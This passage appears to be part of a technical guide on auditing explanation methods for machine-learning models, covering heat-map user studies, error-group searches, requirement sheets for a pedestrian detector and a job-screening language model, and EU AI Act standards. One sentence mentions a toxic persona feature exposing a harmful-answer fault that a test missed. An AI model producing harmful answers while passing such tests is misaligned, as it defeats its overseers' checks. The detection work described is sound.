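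The researchers also simulated an expert who does not know about the tag and sees only images without it. They compared the maps of spurious and normal models on these images and concluded that the differences would not alert anyone. For gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But nothing in these maps pointed to a tag, and the maps of two normal models from separate training runs may differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and reaches a more favourable conclusion for some methods. It finds that explanations often contain information about a spurious feature, but in a form people tend not to notice.

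In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible spurious features and left the other group uninformed. The median ratings for recommending a spurious model, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation shown | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |
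| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Only informed people who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. A TCAV score for "hospital tag" needs little interpretation, but someone has to think of testing that concept first. Explanations lowered uninformed people's ratings of the spurious model from 4 to 3, but influential examples lowered their rating of a normal model by just as much, so the drop may reflect general doubt.

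These results are compatible with the horse example, because the uninformed expert in the simulation never sees an image with the tag, whereas clustering covers every image in the class, including those with the spurious feature. This matters most when the feature is rare. If 1% of images have a tag, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. An expert who wants to find unsuspected features should therefore generate explanations for the whole training set instead of a few examples, though a person must still recognise what the images in each cluster have in common. Clustering has not been tested this strictly, and it would probably do badly with a blurred background, which has no fixed place or shape.

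### Searching for groups of failures

Software can also search for systematic weaknesses without using explanations, by looking for groups of similar inputs on which the model's error rate is high. Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) uses a model trained on images and captions to convert each image into a list of numbers. It then groups images that are similar in content, correct label and the prediction made by the model under examination, and suggests a description in words for each group. In its developers' tests, Domino found 36% of 1,235 known weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

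A cluster is only useful if people can tell what its images have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing 15 people 40 clusters that Domino and a similar program had found for an object detector. The clusters helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people had trouble forming hypotheses from them. A cluster of 20 street scenes may have rain, parked vans and distant pedestrians in common, and the images alone do not show which of these causes the errors.

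Researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS avoid this problem by choosing the descriptions first. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), experts name the dimensions that matter for safety, such as clothing colour or time of day. A general image model labels every picture along these dimensions, and a program searches combinations of the labels for high error rates. Every group it reports therefore already has a meaning. However, the search cannot find a weakness along a dimension that nobody named.

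Errors can be highly concentrated. In the paper's example of about 200,000 images, the overall error rate is 5.6%, but five groups have error rates between 19% and 92%. These groups make up less than 8% of the images and contain about three quarters of the errors. The error rate for the remaining images is 1.5%.

Errors in automatic labels make a weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose a detector misses 12% of people in red sweaters and 5% of everyone else, and only 70% of the people labelled "red sweater" really wear one. The measured miss rate for the group is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 5% = 9.9%. Someone should check a sample of the labels by hand before drawing conclusions from a small difference between groups.

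### The pedestrian in the red sweater

Poretschkin and colleagues describe a search that starts with one error. A detector for a self-driving car misses a pedestrian in a red sweater. The expert marks the sweater in the image, and software searches the dataset for images with similar regions. The expert then measures how well the detector performs on those images.

In an invented example, the test set contains 20,000 pedestrians, and a similarity search finds 200 in red sweaters besides the one in the original image. The expert leaves out the original image, since it was selected only because the detector failed on it. The expert also checks that the 200 images show red sweaters, because the search may return images of red cars or of the same street.

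| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sweater | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 19,800 | 976 | 4.9% |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

If red sweaters made no difference, about 10 of the 1,000 misses would be in this group. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.000065 that 24 or more would be in it by chance. A common shortcut based on the normal curve gives 0.0000025, which is more than 20 times too small, so the exact test is worth the extra computing. The calculation assumes that the pedestrians are independent. If the 24 misses come from consecutive video frames of the same person, they provide little more evidence than a single miss.

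The result is less convincing the more groups the expert has searched, because the usual 5% threshold has to be divided by the number of groups. If a dataset has labels for ten dimensions with five values each, there are 50 groups defined by one value, such as "red", and 1,125 defined by two, such as "red" and "night".

| Groups searched | Corrected threshold | Is 0.000065 below it? |
|---|---|---|
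| 1 (only red sweaters) | 0.05 | Yes |
| 50 (all single values) | 0.001 | Yes |
| 1,175 (single values and pairs) | 0.000043 | No |

The same 24 misses are thus good evidence only if the search was narrow. An expert who tried several starting images should count one group for each, including those that revealed no weakness. If the search was too broad, it is best to collect new images of people in red sweaters and test only this group. If the detector misses 36 of 300 new pedestrians, where a 5% miss rate would give 15, the result needs no correction for the number of groups searched.

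A confirmed weakness still needs a cause. Red sweaters may go along with something else that makes pedestrians hard to detect, so the expert divides the same numbers by time of day:

| | Red sweater | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 4 of 100 missed (4%) | 580 of 17,820 missed (3.3%) |
| Night | 20 of 100 missed (20%) | 396 of 1,980 missed (20%) |

The detector has trouble at night, and half of the people in red sweaters happened to be photographed at night, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Adding more daytime pictures of red sweaters to the training data would not help. The expert can confirm that darkness is the cause by editing the images on which the detector failed. If it is, brightening the images should produce many more detections, and changing the colour of the sweater should produce few.

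### When explanations add to error analysis

The red-sweater search finds a weakness, tests it and narrows down its cause without using an explanation method. It requires correct answers for the test cases and enough cases in each group. Where both are available, an explanation method is useful only if it provides information that error counts don't.

Explanation methods can reveal a fault before it produces errors that a test can count, such as when a model gives right answers for bad reasons. The horse classifier did very well on its test set because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. There were few errors to analyze, but heat maps of its correct decisions highlighted the tag. Similarly, the toxic persona feature revealed a fault when the model's test for harmful answers still returned 0%.

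Explanations can also narrow down the possible causes. If the heat maps for the missed pedestrians highlight street lamps, an expert might check the time of day first, which saves work. The maps may mislead, but dividing the errors by time of day shows whether it is a factor.

In the 2020 experiments, heat maps added little for finding wrong training labels, damaged weights or unfamiliar inputs, and testers did well by looking at the predictions. Neither of the two user studies compared explanations with a systematic search for groups of cases where the model fails, so they cannot show how much explanations would help an expert who already has such a search. Until someone makes that comparison, it is sensible to search the errors first and use explanations mainly on decisions the model gets right.

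## Choosing methods and setting requirements for them

The right explanation method depends on what the expert needs to know, and that depends on what could go wrong. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore consider possible damage before methods. Their catalog sets no fixed minimum values for fidelity, stability or any other measure, because a value that suits one application would be too lenient or too strict for another. Developers have to set their own targets and justify them.

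### From risk to repeated checks

In working order, the catalog's requirements come to eight steps:

1. Analyse the risk. Estimate what damage could follow if experts cannot check the system's outputs, and how likely it is.
2. State the question. Say which part of the system and which behaviour experts have to understand.
3. Set target values, in numbers where possible, and give reasons for them.
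4. Review the current state of the art, choose methods and justify the choice.
5. Run a null test.
6. Test the results against the targets.
7. If several methods serve one purpose, look for gaps between them.
8. Check again once the model is part of a larger system, and after retraining.

The procedure can end with the risk analysis. If a face recognition system wrongly refuses someone entry to a building, a guard can look at the person and correct the mistake. Knowing which facial features caused the error would not help, so the catalog rates the need for transparency as low and requires nothing further. It rates the need as high for a medical diagnosis that nobody can trace.

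Developers set targets before choosing methods because a developer who picks the fidelity measure after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. The catalog also calls for subject specialists to help choose the targets. If a system misses a target, the developer records the shortfall, and the final assessment rates the remaining risk as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. A missed target does not automatically mean that the system fails.

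The choice of method can affect the model itself. For example, training an autoencoder with a penalty that keeps its internal representation readable usually makes it reconstruct its input less accurately. Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to document such drawbacks.

### Matching methods to questions

| Question | Suitable methods | Access needed | Known weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered to this decision? | Shapley values, LIME or integrated gradients, then a removal test | Outputs; gradients for integrated gradients | Results depend on the baseline or neighbourhood, and models that react differently to a removal can get the same numbers |
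| What would change the decision? | Counterfactual search | Outputs | The search may miss smaller changes, and a feature can matter without appearing in the results |
| For which other inputs does the explanation hold? | Anchors rules | Outputs | Rules often cover few cases, and the exceptions may all be of one kind |
| Which internal step went wrong? | Ablation, patching, attribution graphs | Weights and activations | Redundant parts can hide an effect, and different methods name different components |
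| Which training examples caused the error? | Influence functions, then retraining with a control | Weights and training data | The methods struggle when many examples teach the same thing |
| Where does the model fail as a group? | Search for groups with high error rates | Outputs, correct answers and descriptive labels | The search cannot find a weakness that no label describes, and a wide search produces false alarms |
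| Does the model rely on something nobody suspects? | Clustering of heat maps over the whole training set | Usually weights, plus training data | A person has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common |

An assessor's access to the model often determines which explanation method to use. An assessor who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot find out which internal step went wrong, and should record that question as unanswered. A language model's own explanation cannot settle the question, because nobody can check it without access to the activations.

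### Turning a property into a target

A fidelity target has to specify a measure, a set of cases, a value and the number of cases in the test. "High fidelity" is too vague for any result to miss. Suppose an explanation should predict the effect of a removal correctly at least 90% of the time. In a test of 30 cases, all 30 have to pass to give good evidence that the method meets this target. A method that is right exactly 90% of the time would pass all 30 with a probability of only 4%, but would pass 29 or more with a probability of 18%. With 200 cases, 188 passes (94%) are enough, because such a method would pass that many or more only about 3% of the time.

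Meeting several targets is harder than meeting any one of them. If a good method has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Developers should therefore aim well above the minimum or use larger samples, rather than relax a target after a failed test, which would defeat the target's purpose.

Most targets also need a control, such as the effect of covering another region of the same size.

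### A sheet for a pedestrian detector

The developer of a detector for self-driving cars has full access to the network. The experts ask why the detector missed a particular pedestrian, and whether it misses others for the same reason. All values in this sheet are illustrative.

| Requirement | Target | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An explanation for every missed pedestrian within 50 metres | Compare the explanations with the log of misses |
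| Null test | Signed rank correlation below 0.2 between heat maps from the detector and from randomised copies | 200 images, 20 randomised copies |
| Fidelity | Replacing the region that the map blames restores the detection in at least 60% of misses, and replacing a random region of the same size in at most 10% | 200 misses, with replacements taken from similar photographs |
| Depth | Patching the named neurons restores the detection in at least 60% of misses, and patching as many random neurons in the same layers in at most 10% | Activations from a matching image in which the detector finds the pedestrian |
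| Stability | At least 70% overlap between the blamed regions in consecutive frames with nearly equal scores | 500 pairs of frames |
| Complexity | At most three regions per image | Auditors predict the detector's result for 20 edited images and get at least 16 right |
| Weak groups | A higher miss rate than for other pedestrians, confirmed on new images | At least 300 new pedestrians per group |
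| Time | Two working days after an incident | A rehearsal with a stored miss |
| Repetition | After every retraining and every change to the surrounding software | The same tests, with recent images added |

When the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to explain, so the heat map has to explain the low score at the pedestrian's location. The region it highlights may be one that lowers the score, such as a bright lamp, so the fidelity test replaces that region and checks whether the pedestrian is then detected.

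The depth test patches only a small group of neurons because, in a network without connections that skip layers, copying all of one layer's activations from the matching image would always restore the detection, whichever layer the explanation named. The test also compares the named neurons with random ones to check whether they matter more than others.

Auditors can't use heat maps to answer the question about other pedestrians. They need a search like the one for people in red sweaters, followed by a test on new images. If half of the 20 edited images lead to a detection, auditors who guess would get 16 or more right only 0.6% of the time.

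### A sheet for a language model that screens job applications

An employer uses an outside supplier's language model to read applications and decide whom to invite. The model is a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, extend the catalog's approach to such systems. They consider it practically impossible to describe all possible inputs of a foundation model systematically, the way car makers describe driving conditions. They therefore assess whether the model itself is trustworthy separately from whether an application built on it does its particular job. The employer can test the application without waiting for the supplier to show that the model is trustworthy.

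The employer's auditor can submit applications and read the decisions, but cannot see the weights. The auditor wants to know which parts of an application led to an invitation and whether the applicant's name affects the decision. The values are again illustrative.

| Requirement | Target | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Invitations for office jobs, based on applications in English | 200 random invitations a month |
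| Depth | Inputs and outputs only | The audit report makes no claims about internal steps |
| Null test | No sentences named for a stand-in that gives every application the same score | 50 applications |
| Fidelity | Replacing the named sentences with neutral ones turns the invitation into a rejection in at least 90% of cases, and replacing as many random sentences in at most 20% | At least 188 of 200 reversals for the named sentences |
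| Use of the name | Changing only the name changes the decision at most one percentage point more often than running the same application twice | 2,000 applications |
| Stability | Two runs of the explanation method share at least 80% of the named sentences | 200 applications |
| Complexity | At most five sentences | Auditors predict decisions on edited applications |
| Time | One working day for the monthly sample | A timed run |
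| Repetition | After every new model version and every change to the instructions | The same tests on new applications |

The null test uses a stand-in that always returns the same score, because the auditor cannot randomise weights that the supplier keeps secret. A method that removes sentences and measures how the score changes will pass easily. A language model asked to justify the constant score may well write plausible reasons for it, and would then fail.

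The fidelity test covers only invitations. A rejection often depends on something the application lacks, such as a certificate, and removing sentences cannot reveal that. The auditor needs counterfactuals for rejections.

### When two requirements conflict

The catalog requires developers to show that a method can meet all its targets at the same time. Suppose a trial on old applications gives these invented results:

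| Sentences named | Decisions reversed by replacing them | Decisions reversed by replacing random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 4% |
| 8 | 87% | 7% |
| 12 | 95% | 11% |

With five-sentence explanations, the method falls well short of the fidelity target. The developer can allow longer explanations, accept lower fidelity or look for a better method. If no better method is available, the developer has to use the risk analysis to choose between longer explanations and lower fidelity.

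If each explanation names 12 sentences instead of five, the auditor reads 1,400 more sentences a month, which takes about two hours at five seconds each. An explanation that leaves out part of what decided the case could hide the fact that the model penalises a career break for childcare. Avoiding this is worth two hours of reading, so the employer should raise the limit to 12 and keep the fidelity target. The final test then has to use new applications, because the employer used the old ones in setting the limit. In a system that has to give a driver an explanation within a second, keeping the explanation short could matter more than meeting the fidelity target.

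Transparency can also conflict with other areas of trustworthiness. Storing applications lets an auditor reproduce a decision, but it also keeps personal data for longer. Information that helps an auditor understand a model can also help an attacker. Poretschkin and colleagues leave such conflicts to a final assessment across all areas of trustworthiness. Assessors can then accept a gap in one area if the developer shows that the gap is small and that closing it would cause more harm elsewhere.

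### Gaps between methods and later checks

Two methods can both pass their tests and still miss something that influences the decision. In the screening example, replacing sentences reveals the influence of particular statements, and changing the name reveals the influence of the name. Neither would show that the model prefers a certain writing style, because style is a feature of the whole text. Such a preference could put applicants who write in a second language at a disadvantage.

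Under the catalog, developers should search for such gaps wherever technically possible. For example, a tester can plant a fault by instructing a copy of the screening system to reject applications with slightly unidiomatic English, then check whether either method exposes it. If neither does, the tester adds another check, such as rewriting applications in a different style without changing the facts.

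The surrounding system can make a correct explanation irrelevant. In the catalog's example, a monitoring system in a car can override the detector or switch it off after an external fault. Explaining the detector's score then does not show why the car stopped. Similarly, an employer's software might pass only the first two pages of each application to the language model. The auditor should therefore repeat the tests on the complete system.

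The result of an earlier check may no longer hold after retraining, and requirements can also change, for instance because of a new law. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for checks at fixed intervals and a limit beyond which the developer has to act. They prefer test data from current operation to the original test data because the inputs may have changed since the system went into use.

### One score or several minimum values

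Ralinirina and colleagues condense the quality of an explanation into one number, the Trust Score:

Trust Score = α × robustness + β × fidelity, with α + β = 1

Robustness here means stability under slight noise. Robustness and fidelity are each weighted 0.5 unless the auditor changes the weights. An explanation with a robustness of 1.0 and a fidelity of 0.2 then scores 0.6, the same as an explanation with 0.6 for both. A perfectly stable explanation that hardly matches the model can therefore score as well as one that is moderately good in both respects. Changing the weights only changes the values at which this happens. If α, the weight on robustness, is 0.3, an explanation with values of 1.0 and 0.2 scores the same as one with 0.44 for both.

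The proposal has another fault, which a single number makes hard to see. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its formula for fidelity is

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

The fidelity formula gives 1 when removing the top features does not change the prediction at all, although the paper describes a value near 1 as a sign that removing them clearly shifts the prediction. The fire alarm's score is the larger of its two readings, which here are 1 for smoke and 0.2 for heat. An explanation that correctly names smoke gets a fidelity of 0.2, because setting smoke to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.2. An explanation that wrongly names heat gets a fidelity of 1, because setting heat to 0 leaves the score unchanged. If both explanations are perfectly stable, the correct one has a Trust Score of 0.6 and the wrong one has a score of 1.

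For its neural network, the paper reports Trust Scores of 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP. Removing LIME's top three features changed the network's prediction by only 1.6% on average, which the paper presents as proof that those features were important. Measuring fidelity by the relative change in the prediction instead, as the description implies, gives scores of about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which reverses their order.

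Setting a separate minimum for each property prevents a high score on one from hiding a low score on another. With a minimum of 0.5 for both properties, an explanation scoring 1.0 and 0.2 fails, while one scoring 0.6 and 0.6 passes. The drawback is that an explanation can narrowly miss one minimum and fail despite a high score on the other property. Scores of 1.0 and 0.49 fail, for example, while 0.5 and 0.5 pass. Minimums also don't show which of the passing explanations is best.

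Stefanowski describes a way to compare candidates without weighting the quality measures. His group used it for counterfactuals, where these measures can conflict. For instance, the counterfactual closest to the original input may be unrealistic. The group generated counterfactuals with several methods and discarded each one that another matched or beat on every measure and clearly beat on at least one. The rest form a Pareto front. With two measures where higher is better, a counterfactual scoring 1.0 and 0.2 would stay on the front alongside one scoring 0.6 and 0.6, while one scoring 0.5 and 0.5 would be discarded.

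If many candidates remain, the group picks the one closest to an ideal point. With perfect values of 1 and 1 as the ideal, the lopsided candidate is 0.8 away and the balanced one is 0.57 away. The definition of distance reintroduces weights, even if nobody states them.

Minimum values are the better basis for approving a method, because an assessor can defend each one by pointing to a risk. A Pareto front is then useful for choosing among the methods that pass. A weighted score adds little to either task, and anyone who publishes one should publish its parts too.

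### A framework for medical devices

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a framework for testing and reporting explanations in medical AI. All of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration. A method has to pass four checks in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: similar inputs get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what medical experts consider correct.
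3. Fidelity: the explanation matches how the model works.
4. Usefulness: the explanation helps medical staff do the task better or faster.

The order saves money, because only the check for usefulness needs a study with medical staff. The results go on a scorecard. The first part names the method and describes its intended use, its known failures and how the developer validated it. The second part gives the measurements. Like the catalog, the framework sets no minimum values.

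The researchers tried the first three checks on 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known position. They compared two kinds of heat map for a lesion detector. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see what they contribute, and Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's activations. Lowering the radiation dose or rotating the image changed the heat maps noticeably, while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM marked the lesions better and had higher fidelity.

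The fixed order is unsuitable for experts who look for faults. A heat map that correctly shows that a classifier uses patient information in the background of the image would fail the plausibility check and never reach the fidelity check. Lago and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring the two properties independently, but their procedure tests fidelity only if the explanation is plausible. That is reasonable for doctors, for whom they designed the framework. Auditors can adopt the scorecard but should test fidelity regardless of plausibility.

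### Certification in practice

Little has been published about applying the catalog. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used it on an art installation that records its viewers and changes a film's plot according to their facial expressions. In an earlier attempt, they could only list the system's shortcomings, because nobody was maintaining its emotion recognition software any more. This time they rebuilt the network, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

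The assessment led the team to adapt the training and test data, because the original data did not contain enough information about age and ethnic background to test for fairness. Technical tests then revealed further problems with documentation, test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance. Autischer and colleagues found the catalog most valuable as a guide during development, when teams can write the documentation as they work.

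They completed only two of the catalog's six areas, reliability and fairness. Other areas had the same medium level of risk, but the team had no time for them, which gives some idea of the effort involved. They did not complete the transparency area, so the exercise provides no evidence on whether the requirements for explanations are workable. The same people built and assessed the system. The catalog allows for independent testers, whose work counts as more reliable under the catalog than a developer's own documentation.

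### The EU AI Act and current standards

The EU AI Act, as published in 2024, has separate provisions for users and experts. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are users in the catalog's sense. Article 11, which is more relevant to experts, requires technical documentation that describes the system's general logic and main design choices so that authorities and assessors can check it. Neither article sets a minimum for the fidelity or stability of explanations. US credit-denial notices, by contrast, must give the factors that the lender actually used.

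The dates have moved. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, takes account of an amendment adopted in May 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

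The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so an employer with a system like the one above has until December 2027 to comply. But the 2024 text leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

Late standards are one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a high-risk system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. This standard covers how a provider organises its work. The European Parliament lists the others as still in development.

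The planned standard on transparency is prEN 18229-2, where "pr" marks a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain terms, requirements and guidance for all sectors, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. A companion draft covers human oversight, and its public consultation ends on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

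International standards offer some help in the meantime. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, but Autischer and colleagues point out that certification under it does not establish that any particular system complies with the Act. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent. Its final draft dates from June 2025, according to DIN's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025).

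VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, defines explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result", a definition it takes from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11. An assessor needs more than this, because people can feel that they understand a system after reading a false explanation. To show that an explanation is true of the model, a developer still has to choose a fidelity test and set its target.
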